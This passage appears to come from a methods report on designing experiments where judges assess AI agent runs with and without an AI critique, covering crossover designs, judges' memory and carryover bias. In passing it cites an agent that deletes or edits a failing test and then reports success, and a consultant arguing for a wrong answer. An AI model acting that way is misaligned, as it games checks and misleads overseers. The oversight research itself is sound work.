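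This rule used up questions quickly. Only 200 were suitable for human judges, and every round of development needed fresh ones. Differences between rounds could therefore come from the questions as well as from changes to the debates. The baseline has the same problem, because the judges who had no help, and were right 60% of the time, answered a separate batch of 24 questions. Debate's 28-point advantage over no help is too large to be explained by question difficulty alone, but its exact size is less certain than that of the paired difference between debate and consultancy.

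The trial also had a version of the strictness problem. A trusting judge does well when the consultant argues for the right answer and badly when the consultant argues for the wrong one, and random assignment gave some judges a larger share of honest consultants than others. To compare judges, the researchers therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two results.

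### Forty-five cases and fifteen readers

Having each reader assess every case is impractical if a case takes an hour. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, tested whether an AI agent called ClinGeX helps specialists interpret genetic findings. The specialists worked without AI, with the general-purpose chatbot DeepSeek, or with ClinGeX. Each of the three tasks had its own 45 cases and 15 readers. Each reader assessed nine cases, three under each condition, and three different readers assessed each case, one under each condition.

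This design extends the two-by-two idea to three conditions and many small blocks. Each task needed 135 readings, compared with 2,025 if all 15 readers had assessed all 45 cases under all three conditions. For one of the tasks, readers reported a median of 60 minutes per case without AI. At that pace, the full version would have taken a reader 45 hours for the unaided cases alone. The 45 rare-disease cases came from only 25 patients, so the researchers made sure that no reader saw two cases from the same patient.

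Converted to counts, the numbers of correct conclusions were:

| Task | Without AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying genetic variants | 10 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Interpreting rare-disease findings | 13 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Choosing next steps in cancer cases | 14 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

ClinGeX's advantage is large enough to detect even with so few readings. In all three tasks, its differences from both other conditions were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that DeepSeek made readers worse is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues cite its lower scores in two tasks as a sign of the risk from AI hallucinations, but the differences are three and five readings out of 45, which chance could easily produce.

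Their statistical model allowed readers and cases to differ in their average results, but it assumed that ClinGeX helped every reader equally, which is the same as setting ω to zero in the formula above. If some readers gained much more than others, the reported intervals are probably too narrow.

### Twelve people and eight agent runs

The closest work to the running example is by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft, whose participants judged finished runs of a web-browsing agent. Their second study compared three ways of summarising a run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. All twelve participants used all three summaries, but each summary had its own three tasks. Accuracy was 57% with the flowchart, 63% with the linked text and 77% with the checklist. The researchers acknowledge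 that they did not balance the tasks. Easier tasks could account for some or all of the checklist's 20-point lead over the flowchart.

The final study fixed this. Twelve new participants each judged two sets of four runs, one with a plain record of the agent's actions and the other with a new interface built around the checklist. The study balanced which set went with which interface and which interface came first. Each set contained two correct and two incorrect answers, so a participant's tendency to accept or reject answers should also cancel out.

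Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 verdicts) with the plain record and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new interface. The reported effect size is a Hedges' *g* of 0.18, which is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Values around 0.2 count as small. The 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Treating the 96 verdicts as independent gives a similarly wide interval for the difference in accuracy, from about −13 to 21 percentage points.

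No participant judged a run twice, every participant used both interfaces, and every run had six verdicts under each. Because of this balancing, better participants or easier runs could not favour either interface. But the interfaces differed by two verdicts, and balancing does not remove the chance variation in individual verdicts. The difference would have to be about 25 points for an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

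Eight runs are also a very small sample for drawing conclusions about agent runs in general. If the benefit of the interface varied between runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of runs alone would add about 9 points to the standard error, however many people took part. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low power and suggest another reason for the small difference. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out performance under the two conditions.

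### Judges that do not remember

A language model used as a judge starts each session with only the text it receives, called its context. If the experimenter gives it run 17 with the critique in a fresh context, it has no memory of judging the same run from the transcript alone. The same model can then judge the run under both conditions without the first judgment affecting the second, and its quirks cancel when the experimenter compares the two.

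Researchers routinely have model judges assess the same debate or question more than once, which would not work with people. Khan and colleagues had their model judges assess each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time, because the models tended to favour the debater in one position. A person would probably recognise the debate and repeat the first answer. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each of nine tasks, with four oversight protocols, one or two baselines in which the judge answered alone, and several judge models. In the consultancy protocol, a consultant argued for the right answer to each question in one session and for the wrong answer in another. A human judge who remembered the first session would already have heard the opposing case.

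If the same model judges an episode under both conditions, the experimenter should start a new conversation for the second verdict so that the model can't read its first. The experimenter should also clear any memories the software stores between sessions and reset any folder where the model could have left notes, since either could reveal the earlier verdict.

Repeated verdicts from one model also come from a single judge, so *m* in the formula is 1 however many times the model runs. Repetition reduces random variation in the estimate, but it doesn't show how much the critique would help a different judge. Khan and colleagues found that three judge models reached different accuracies on the same debates, so a result from one model may not hold even for other models.

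It may hold still less for people. In the same paper, model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 54% with consultancy, a gap of 22 points. Human judges were also more accurate with debate, but by 10 points. Part of this difference may be due to different sets of questions. Models and people also seemed to respond to different arguments. The model judges found one AI debater far more persuasive than another, but human judges' results were very similar with the two.

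Model judges are therefore most useful for preliminary work, such as finding out which critiques help on which runs. To learn whether the critique helps human reviewers, an experimenter still needs people who each read a given run only once.

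## How long do judges remember an episode?

After about seven weeks, radiologists can no longer tell X-rays they have seen before from new ones. None of the studies below measured how long people remember an agent transcript, but there are reasons to expect that they remember it longer than an X-ray. How long they remember it matters for same-judge pairing with human judges.

### How memory distorts the comparison

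A judge who recognises a run may repeat her earlier verdict. In the running example, accuracy is 60% from the transcript alone (A) and 75% with the critique (B). Suppose judges repeat their verdicts on 40% of the runs. Accuracy under B then falls to 69% for judges who start with A, and accuracy under A rises to 66% for judges who start with B. Either order gives an estimated gain of 9 points instead of 15. Repeated verdicts also leave fewer discordant pairs, so the standard error falls from 7.5 points to 6.0 and the experiment looks more precise even though its estimate is too low.

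A judge may remember a bug she found on the first reading, which makes the critique seem more helpful than it was. Suppose a second reading makes judges 10 points more accurate under either condition. If they all start with A, the estimated gain from B is 25 points, 10 of which come from the second reading.

Having half of the judges start with B cancels this second error, as long as rereading helps equally under both conditions. Repeated verdicts still pull the estimate towards zero, whichever condition comes first. To avoid them, the experimenter needs judges who have forgotten the run or never seen it.

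Judges can cancel the advantage of same-judge pairing over the counterbalanced design by repeating even a small share of their old verdicts. In the earlier comparison of layouts, a bias of 1.7 points was enough to do this. If the true gain is 15 points, judges would produce that bias by repeating old verdicts on about one run in nine.

### Recognising a run and recalling the verdict

A judge can recognise a run without remembering her verdict on it, and familiarity alone does not let her deliberately repeat that verdict. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) describes a standard memory test that separates "remembering", which brings back details of the earlier encounter, from "knowing", a feeling of familiarity without the details.

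After little more than a day, people can say they remember a case without giving any correct detail about it, as Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) found in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*. In their main analysis, 33 radiologists each read ten chest radiographs, believing they were trying out a reporting tool. At least 24 hours later (median 34.9 hours), they read twelve more, six of them follow-up images of patients from the first session and six of new patients. The radiologists said they remembered 99 of the 198 repeat patients, but also 40 of the 198 new ones. Only five of these 139 claims came with a correct detail from the first session, either the patient's invented name or the case's position in the sequence.

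Some of the 99 correct claims must have been guesses. If radiologists say "yes" to 20% of the patients they do not remember and to 50% of repeat patients, they truly recognised about 37% of the repeat patients. The calculation is (*H* − *F*)/(1 − *F*), where *H* is the share of repeat patients they claim to have seen before and *F* is the share of new patients they claim to have seen before.

Fink and colleagues studied whether radiologists could identify anonymised patients, so they did not ask about the earlier diagnosis. A diagnosis is probably easier to remember than an invented name. If judges of agent runs repeated their verdict on 37% of runs, a 15-point gain would shrink by 5.6 points. If they repeated it on only 2.5% of runs, the rate at which the radiologists recalled a name or position, the gain would shrink by 0.4 points. For a gap of a day or two, the reduction could be anywhere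 in that range.

An earlier reading may also affect a judge who doesn't remember it. For example, she might skim a passage she once checked and found harmless, without knowing why it seems safe. *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* reports that previously seen images influenced how trained clinicians judged simulated tumours. That effect is between successive images, so it may not last for weeks.

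An experimenter can look for signs that judges remember an episode in how they behave. Brunye, Konold and colleagues (2023), in *Do Physicians Remember Cases?*, studied 48 resident pathologists over gaps of 9 to 39 months, looking for faster reviews, higher confidence and lower perceived difficulty on cases the pathologists had seen before. An oversight experiment can easily record all three.

### What radiologists and pathologists remember

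Medical researchers often have the same person read a case twice, with a gap between readings (a *washout*) meant to let memory fade. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 experiments from two radiology journals and found that 68 were open to memory bias. Of these, 30 ordered the conditions in a way that reduces the bias, for example by having half the readers start with each condition. Another 15 (22.1%) used an order that may create it, usually by showing everyone the same condition first. The rest mixed the conditions within a session or did not report the order.

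The median gap was 14 days. Haygood and colleagues conclude that seven weeks should be enough, but the gap was that long in only seven of the 52 experiments that reported it. Haygood and colleagues also expect conscious memory to play only a minor role even without a gap, if the experimenter takes other precautions such as changing the order of the images.

A long gap between readings does not correct for a fixed order of conditions. In *Bringing light to the reading room* (Joyce, Kassar and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read a set of brain scans in a bright room, then reread them in a dim room more than six months later. Because all four followed the same order, any improvement over those months would have favoured the dim room.

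The seven-week figure comes from Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*. Eleven radiologists tried to memorise 72 radiographs of bones and joints, each shown for three seconds. They then looked at another 72, half of them repeats, and said which they had seen before. On an immediate test they claimed to recognise 73% of the repeats and 19% of the new images. (The paper reports 72% of answers correct, but these two rates imply 77%.) In a second round with different images, the test came 27 to 68 days later, 50 days on average. They claimed to recognise 47% of the repeats and 47% of the new images, no better than guessing. The standard error was one percentage point, so the radiologists are unlikely to have truly recognised more than about one repeat in twelve.

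Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017), in *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, found something similar with a simpler check. They emailed 12 chest radiographs to 24 intensive-care doctors and two months later sent the same 12 mixed with 12 new ones. The doctors identified 51.9% correctly. But the paper describes no reading task for the first email, so some doctors may barely have looked at the images.

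The table puts these results side by side. The last column uses the correction for guessing.

| Study | First exposure | Gap | Repeats called "seen" | New cases called "seen" | Truly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | 72 bone and joint radiographs, 3 seconds each | None | 73% | 19% | 67% |
| Fink and colleagues | 10 chest radiographs, each with a report to complete | Median 35 hours | 50% | 20% | 37% |
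| Evans and colleagues | 72 bone and joint radiographs, 3 seconds each | Average 50 days | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 12 chest radiographs, by email | Two months | 55% | 51% | 8% |

The rows differ in more than the time gap, so they do not form a forgetting curve. Fink and colleagues also used new images of the same patients, and radiologists would probably have recognised identical images more often.

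Other studies with short gaps found weaker memory. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge*, Haygood, Liu and colleagues showed 13 radiologists two sets of 40 chest radiographs that shared 20 images. The radiologists told old images from new with 60.7% accuracy overall, and warning them about the memory test did not improve it. The 2018 review by Haygood, Smith and Sun describes memory after gaps of minutes to a few days as slightly better than chance. It also cites a study in which a two-day gap was too short to prevent memory bias with combined PET and CT scans.

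Results from pathology suggest slower forgetting. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), Campbell and colleagues had three pathologists diagnose 60 slides they had seen before and 60 they had not, and say which were familiar. *Validation of digital microscopy* (Bertram, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021) reports that they recalled 40% of slides after two weeks and 31% after four. According to the same paper, the College of American Pathologists recommends a washout of at least two weeks for comparing digital slides with a microscope. The recall rates need correcting for guesses. If the pathologists had also claimed to recognise 20% of the new slides, as the radiologists in the 2026 study did with new patients, true recognition would be 25% after two weeks and about 14% after four. Even 14% is above the one run in nine (about 11%) at which same-judge pairing loses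 its advantage, if judges repeat their verdict on every run they recognise.

Similar average scores in two sessions are not evidence that readers have forgotten the cases, because readers who remembered and repeated every answer would also score the same twice. For example, in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart. Their average score for telling cancers from normal images was 0.73 the first time and 0.72 the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

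The individual ratings suggest that the readers did not remember the mammograms. A typical reader's two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). But each mammogram was on the screen for half a second, so there was little to remember.

### Why people may remember an agent's run for longer

A judge spends far longer on a transcript than these readers spent on an image. *TRAIL*'s annotators took 30 minutes per transcript at the low end, which is 600 times the three seconds spent on each radiograph in the seven-week experiment.

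Agent runs are also more varied than chest radiographs. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists correctly identified 85% of photographs as old or new when the set mixed beaches, mountains, cities and other scenes. They were correct for 67% of photographs when the set contained only forests, and for 65% of chest radiographs. Forty runs on different programming tasks are probably more like the mixed scenes than the radiographs. Runs from a single code repository would be harder to tell apart.

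Unusual details also make an episode easier to remember. Haygood and Evans describe an experiment in which recognition of pictures of doors fell from 85% to 65% after the researchers removed distinctive features such as a decorative handle. An agent that deletes a failing test and then reports success has done something just as distinctive, and a judge can remember it as a single sentence. Expertise probably helps, since programmers remember meaningful material from their field better than novices do.

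However, Evans and colleagues cite research showing that people remember pictures far better than words. People also forget details of events they took part in. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* discusses interviews in which doctors explain their decisions with the patient's chart in front of them. In one study, researchers had to exclude several charts because the doctors could not recall whether they had discussed screening with patients seen in the previous two weeks.

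Judges are therefore likely to remember a strange failure for months and soon forget a routine success, which makes the bias harder to predict. In the earlier example, the critique produced a gain of 30 points on a faulty run and a loss of 20 on a sound one. If judges repeated their old verdicts 40% of the time on faulty runs and never on sound ones, the gain on faulty runs would shrink to 18 points. The average would then be −1 point instead of 5, and a helpful critique would appear slightly harmful.

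Evans and colleagues advise against using images with unique incidental abnormalities. An experimenter could similarly leave out runs with bizarre events unrelated to the verdict. Leaving out memorable failures would be a mistake, because oversight is meant to catch them. Memorability is also hard to predict. Three chest specialists sorted the chest radiographs by how easy they would be to recognise, but their ratings did not predict which ones other radiologists recognised.

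For transcripts, seven weeks is best treated as the minimum gap, and the experimenter should test whether it was long enough for judges to forget the episode. But a longer gap gives judges more time to drop out or change their standards.

### Checking whether judges recognise the runs

The check needs some runs that the judges have not seen. In the running example, a judge who returns to the 40 runs for the second session would also get 20 new ones of the same kind, in random order. She should be asked whether she has read each run before only after she gives her verdict, so that the question does not prompt her to search her memory while she is judging. Nobody should mention this question in the first session. If she recognises the run, she can also say what she remembers about it, which helps to separate familiarity from recall.

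The experimenter then compares how often judges say "yes" to old and new runs. A "yes" rate of 50% for old runs could mean substantial memory or none, depending on the rate for new ones. With eight judges, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or somewhat more because each judge's answers tend to be alike. For one judge the margin would be over 20 points, so the experimenter cannot use the check to tell which judges remember. At ten minutes a run, the check adds 3 hours and 20 minutes of reading per judge. The new runs do not need trusted answers if they are used only for this check.

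The answers also let the analyst compare results on recognised and unrecognised runs. *Consistency of response and image recognition, pulmonary nodules* (Haygood, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used this comparison to study whether recognising a radiograph affects how consistently radiologists interpret it. In an oversight experiment, the analyst would calculate the gain from the critique separately for each group. A much smaller gain on recognised runs would fit with judges repeating their old verdicts.

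But the same pattern could appear if memory had no effect. Judges are more likely to recognise a run with a glaring bug, and nearly all of them catch such a bug with or without the critique, so the gain on these runs would be close to zero. The critique might also draw attention to a fault that jogs the judge's memory, so the condition itself would affect which runs count as recognised. Judges will also claim to recognise some new runs and fail to recognise some old ones, and an old run may influence them even if they do not recognise it. For these reasons, the experimenter should not simply drop the recognised runs and report the rest as free of memory bias.

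The comparison is fairer if the experimenter randomly selects the runs for the first session, separately for each judge. In the second session, each judge reads those runs again and an equal number of new ones, all with the critique. Any systematic difference in accuracy between old and new runs must then come from the earlier reading, whether or not the judge remembers it. However, this version needs trusted answers for the new runs. With eight judges each reading 20 old and 20 new runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the comparison could detect a large memory effect but not a bias of 1.7 points.

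## What else carries over from one condition to the next, and how much bias is worth accepting?

Judges can carry knowledge, habits and tiredness from one condition into the other even if they never read the same episode twice. This biases the comparison only if one condition carries over more than the other. In the running example, a paired estimate is more accurate on average than an unpaired one until the difference in carryover reaches about 14 percentage points. With ten times as many episodes, that limit drops to under 5 points.

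### What judges bring with them

Unlike memory of a particular run, most other kinds of carryover also affect the counterbalanced design.

A critique can teach a judge which errors to look for. Suppose the critiques in several runs point out that the agent edited a test to make it pass. When the judge later reads only the transcripts, she will probably check the test files herself. Her accuracy under A rises, so the critiques appear to help less than they actually did.

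Working with the critique can also make her less careful. After 20 runs in which it found the faults for her, she may have stopped reading the command log closely. If the habit persists once the critique is gone, her accuracy under A falls and the critique appears to help more than it did. The same critique can therefore bias the result in either direction. (Reliance that builds up while she still has the critique is part of the effect of B, and the experiment should count it.)

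Fatigue lowers accuracy in the second session, whichever condition comes first. The tutorial *The Problem of Carryover Effects (2 of 2)* treats tiredness, boredom and practice as roughly symmetric in a simple colour-naming experiment, so counterbalancing can control them. The symmetry is less certain with long transcripts. If reading without a critique is more tiring, judges who start with A will be more tired in their second session than judges who start with B.

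Standards can also shift over a long series of episodes. Kataria, Öman and colleagues (2023), in *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, looked for such a shift in two earlier studies where each radiologist had compared 500 or 600 pairs of abdominal CT images over several months. Some images used a strong noise-reduction setting that gave them an unfamiliar, blotchy look. One radiologist felt more tolerant of these images by the end, and the researchers expected ratings to improve with time.

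In the first study, ratings of the strong setting got worse on two criteria. The radiologists preferred a milder setting for liver tissue from the start, and the odds of a better rating for the strong setting roughly halved by the end. For kidneys, they preferred the strong setting early on, but that preference disappeared. In the second study, the strong setting's ratings for image noise improved. The readers saw both settings side by side throughout, so neither had an advantage from being seen earlier or later. But the average preference depended on how many pairs they had rated, and readers' own sense of the change was unreliable.

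A judge may also estimate what share of the runs is faulty. If half the runs she read with the critique were faulty, she may expect the same of the next batch and use that expectation to settle doubtful cases. Khan and colleagues gave some judges a larger share of honest consultants than others, which makes such guesses less useful.

Judges who talk to each other can pass knowledge between conditions. If a judge who has read the critique of run 17 mentions that the agent deleted a test, a colleague who later judges that run from the transcript alone will already know part of what the critique said. Using separate groups of judges prevents this only if the groups have no contact.

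Finally, participants who work under both conditions can see what the experiment compares. Greenwald (1976) calls this sensitization in *Within-Subjects Designs*, a guide to choosing between repeated exposure and separate groups. Workers who notice that their room's lighting keeps changing may form a theory about the study and act on it. Similarly, judges who have a critique in only one of two sessions may guess that the researchers hope it helps, and try harder when they have it.

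### What a washout can remove

A washout works if the effect of the earlier condition fades by itself. Penn State's *15.2*, a lesson on the disadvantages of crossover trials, suggests a gap of at least five half-lives for a drug, which leaves about 3% of the dose in the blood. But no gap reverses a lasting change. The lesson's examples are permanent liver damage and what people learn from an educational test. A cure is another example, because a patient cured by the first drug is no longer ill when the second treatment begins. Similarly, a judge who learns in one condition that agents sometimes edit their tests will still know it in the next, even after seven weeks.

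The answers in this table follow from how each effect arises, since none of the studies here measured them in judges of agent runs.

| What the judge brings | Does a gap remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which errors to look for | No | Teaching all judges the common errors before the first session |
| Reliance on the critique | Perhaps, if old habits return | Unscored practice without the critique before the session under A |
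| Fatigue | Yes, often overnight | Shorter sessions |
| Shifted standards | Uncertain | Written criteria that judges reread before each session |
| A guess at the share of faulty runs | No | Varying the share and telling judges that it varies |
| Information from other judges | No, and a longer gap gives more time to talk | Judges from separate teams |
| Awareness of what the study compares | No | Changing other features of the task as a distraction |

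Training the judges first changes what the experiment measures. If they already know the common errors, Δ measures how much the critique helps trained judges, which may be less than it helps newcomers. Greenwald says the choice of design should depend on which of these the researcher wants to know. If the researcher is studying a well-practised skill, people can practise until they stop improving and then work under every condition. Learning how a treatment affects people without practice requires separate groups.

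None of this applies to a language model that starts every verdict in a fresh context.

### The bias in an AB/BA crossover

In the simplest crossover, half of the judges work under A and then B, and the other half under B and then A. Let *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> be average accuracy under each condition without carryover, so that Δ = *m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>. Let π be the change in accuracy that any judge shows in the second period, from practice or fatigue. Condition A leaves behind an effect λ<sub>A</sub> on the judgements that follow it, and condition B leaves behind λ<sub>B</sub>. (Neither has anything to do with the λ that stood for luck in the comparison of layouts.)

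| Sequence | First period | Second period | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | *m*<sub>A</sub> | *m*<sub>B</sub> + π + λ<sub>A</sub> | Δ + π + λ<sub>A</sub> |
| BA | *m*<sub>B</sub> | *m*<sub>A</sub> + π + λ<sub>B</sub> | Δ − π − λ<sub>B</sub> |

Averaging the last column over the two sequences gives

Δ − (λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub>)/2.

The experimenter has half of the judges start with each condition so that the period effect π cancels. Carryover also cancels if λ<sub>A</sub> = λ<sub>B</sub>. If they differ, half of the difference remains as bias.

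In the running example, suppose judges who start with the critique keep all of its benefit when they later work without it. Judges in the AB sequence go from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 points. Judges in the BA sequence are right 75% of the time in both periods, a gain of zero. The average gain is 7.5 points, half the true effect. If the critique instead left judges careless, so that they scored only 50% when they later worked alone, the BA gain would be 25 points and the estimate would be 20 points.

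Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the same bias without assuming that the treatment or the carryover affects everyone equally. Some judges may learn a lot from the critique and others nothing, but the estimate is unbiased as long as the *average* carryover is the same in both sequences. They also show that the first-period comparison is unbiased, because nobody has yet worked under another condition, while the second-period comparison is off by the full carryover difference. Averaging the two periods therefore gives a bias of half that difference.

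Equal carryover is a reasonable assumption for two wordings of a survey question, but it is harder to defend when only one condition includes a critique. Judges can learn to read transcripts under either condition, but only under B can they also learn from the critique's explanations of errors, which the transcript does not contain.

### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists call unequal carryover asymmetric transfer. It can even reverse the sign of an effect, as the illustrative scores in *Carryover Effects (3 of 4)* show:

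| | When given first | When given second |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A1 | 8 | 10 |
| Condition A2 | 5 | 15 |

Among people doing their first condition, A1 scores 3 points higher than A2. But A2 gains 10 points from coming second, while A1 gains only 2. Averaged over both positions, A2 scores 10 and A1 scores 9, so the worse condition appears better even though the design is perfectly counterbalanced.

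According to Greenwald, the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned in 1973 that researchers should ordinarily avoid exposing the same people to several treatments, or should back up the results with separate groups. Experiments on stress give this some support, because people's performance in the control condition can depend on which stress they undergo in the other condition.

Greenwald accepted that such effects occur but disputed that separate groups are always the correct benchmark. A person who receives only one treatment still adapts to it. For example, in a reaction-time test with a fixed delay before the signal, people learn to expect the signal at that moment. Greenwald advised choosing the design that resembles the setting where the results are meant to apply.

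For oversight, this depends on how reviewers will work. If they will have a critique for every run, a group of judges who always have one is the better model. If they will have critiques for only some runs, they will carry habits from one kind of run to the other, and a crossover reproduces part of that. The difference between A and B in that setting is sensible to estimate, although it is no longer the Δ for judges who have never worked in the other condition.

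### When the bias outweighs the gain in precision

A slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth, on average, than an unbiased one that varies a lot. The usual measure of this closeness is the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

The limits that follow are illustrative arithmetic from the running example's counts. Pairing lowered the standard error there from 10.3 to 7.5 points, which is a variance of 0.0057 instead of 0.0107. If the paired verdicts come from a crossover, the paired estimate has the smaller mean squared error as long as

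0.0057 + ((λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub>)/2)² < 0.0107.

The squared bias must therefore stay below 0.005, which means a bias of less than 7.1 points and a carryover difference of less than about 14 points, almost as large as the 15-point effect itself. With 40 runs, pairing is worth using even if there is a good deal of carryover.

With 400 runs and the same proportions, both variances are a tenth as large, and so is the difference between them. The squared bias must then stay below 0.0005, which limits the carryover difference to about 4.5 points. More episodes reduce the variance but not the bias, so pairing benefits a large study less. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes.

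The table below shows the typical error (root mean squared error) and how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true effect, using a normal approximation.

| Design and carryover difference | Typical error, 40 runs | Interval contains Δ, 40 runs | Typical error, 400 runs | Interval contains Δ, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, 0 points | 7.5 points | 95% | 2.4 points | 95% |
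| Paired, 5 points | 7.9 | 94% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Paired, 10 points | 9.0 | 90% | 5.5 | 45% |
| Paired, 15 points | 10.6 | 83% | 7.9 | 12% |
| Separate runs and judges | 10.3 | 95% | 3.3 | 95% |

A paired design can have a smaller mean squared error and still give an invalid confidence interval. Bias shifts the centre of the interval, and the width does not allow for that shift because it comes from the standard error alone. At the break-even point, where the paired and unpaired designs are equally accurate, the paired interval contains the true effect only about 84% of the time, whatever the number of runs. If the carryover difference stays fixed while the study grows, that percentage falls towards zero, as Liu and Zhang point out, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. An experimenter who can put an upper limit on the carryover difference can widen the interval by half that limit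 on each side.

These figures leave out differences between judges, which matter if the alternative to a crossover is to have one group of judges for A and another for B, all reading the same 40 runs. In the earlier comparison with eight judges, the standard error was 9.8 points with separate groups and 6.8 with the counterbalanced design. With those assumed values, the limit on the carryover difference is again about 14 points, but here it depends on the number of judges, not the number of runs. With 80 judges it would be 4.5 points, because two groups of 40 are fairly well matched.

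### How large carryover is in practice

The best measurements come from survey experiments, which are distantly related to oversight experiments. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, reported that asking people the same question more than once made estimates more precise without changing the effects. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this claim in six experiments across three samples, with 13,163 American adults in total. For each person and experiment, they randomized whether to measure the outcome once or twice.

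Measuring twice reduced the standard error by a median of 49%, but shrank the estimated effect by a median of 20%. Three of the six experiments were the closest to a crossover, because everyone in the repeated version answered both wordings of a question, for example about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". In these three combined, the effect shrank by an estimated 15%, which was not statistically significant, partly because the effect grew by 77% in one of the nine tests.

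A wish to be consistent could produce such shrinkage, as repeated verdicts do. In the running example, losing 20% of a 15-point gain is a bias of 3 points, the same bias that a carryover difference of 6 points would produce. By the limits above, that bias would be acceptable with 40 runs but not with 400.

Jordan and colleagues found a similar dependence on sample size when they simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that repeated measurement shrinks the effect by 20% and halves the standard error. With about 400 observations, the average error was 0.052 with repeated measurement and 0.079 without. With about 1,600, the errors were almost equal, at 0.041 and 0.040. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurement for most surveys, because researchers usually care more about whether an effect exists and its direction than about its exact size.

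Putting other questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage, which was very slightly larger when the measurements were further apart. This suggests that a few minutes of unrelated work does not work as a washout. Most people finished the survey in 5 to 10 minutes, so the result is little evidence about gaps of days or weeks.

Repeated measurement can also enlarge an effect, as McDonald and Hanmer (2023) found in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. They had considered that people might either anchor on their first answer, which would shrink the effects, or take the chance to revise it, which would enlarge them.

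Carryover can also be estimated from the difference between the two periods of published crossovers. Liu and Zhang did this for eight papers with significant results. Ignoring its sign, the carryover difference averaged 35% of the estimated effect, or about 5 points for a 15-point gain, and ranged from 7% to 70%. The true average is probably lower, because random error inflates the average when signs are ignored.

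A critique could affect later conditions more than a survey question does, because it is longer and explains its reasons. Researchers who expect strong carryover sometimes don't use pairing at all. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied how people's trust changes when a human course adviser makes a mistake and an AI system catches it. They gave each participant only one version of the interaction, to avoid carryover and learning. This was sensible for a study of trust, because a participant who has seen one adviser make a mistake may judge the next adviser differently.

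It reduced precision, because the 157 participants were divided among six conditions, with about 26 in each. The study had 79.9% power to detect a medium-sized interaction (*f* = 0.25) between the adviser's mistakes and the type of AI involvement, and 73.4% power for comparisons among the 109 people whose version included AI. The adviser's mistakes clearly reduced trust in the adviser, but the type of AI involvement had no significant effect, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out smaller interactions.

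### How much carryover would change the conclusion?

An experimenter who uses a crossover can report how large the carryover difference would have to be to overturn the result. Liu and Zhang give a formula for an estimate that is significant at the 5% level. With *t* as the estimate divided by its standard error, the carryover difference must be at least

2(1 − 1.96/|*t*|)

times the estimate for the corrected interval to include zero. In the eight papers, this threshold averaged 1.17 times the estimated effect, well above the average carryover difference of 0.35.

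In the running example, *t* is 1.99 by the normal approximation, and a carryover difference of 0.4 points would make the result non-significant. With 400 runs and the same proportions, *t* is 6.3, and the difference would have to reach about 21 points to do the same. A large crossover can therefore show that the critique helps, even if carryover makes the estimated size of the benefit unreliable.

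The direction of the carryover also matters. Carryover can overturn a finding that the critique helps only if it inflated the estimate, for example because judges came to rely on the critique and were careless when they later worked without it. Lessons that judges keep from the critique shrink the estimate instead, so correcting for them would make the estimated benefit larger. After a positive result, the experimenter should look mainly for signs of reliance, such as judges in the BA sequence spending less time on each transcript than judges who start with A. After a null result, the more likely concern is that the critique taught judges enough to do well without it.

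## Which order and assignment schemes from clinical trials fit, and how are the results analysed?

A crossover with four sequences best fits the 40 coding runs. The experimenter divides the runs into two sets of 20, and every judge assesses one set from the transcript alone (condition A) and the other with the critique (condition B). The four sequences balance which condition comes first and which set goes with it. The analysis uses all the verdicts, even if a test suggests carryover.

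### The AB/BA crossover

An AB/BA crossover cancels practice and fatigue but leaves half of any carryover difference as bias.

In *Cross-over trials*, Bland demonstrates the analysis with data on a homeopathic remedy for mental fatigue. Volunteers took the remedy on one occasion and a placebo on another, and did an accuracy test each time. Bland knew the treatments only as A and B. People who took A first scored 0.9 points lower on A than on B, while people who took B first scored 3.0 points higher on A. The average of these differences, 1.1 points in favour of A, is the estimated treatment effect (*p* = 0.3). Half the gap between them, 1.9 points, is the improvement from the first occasion to the second.

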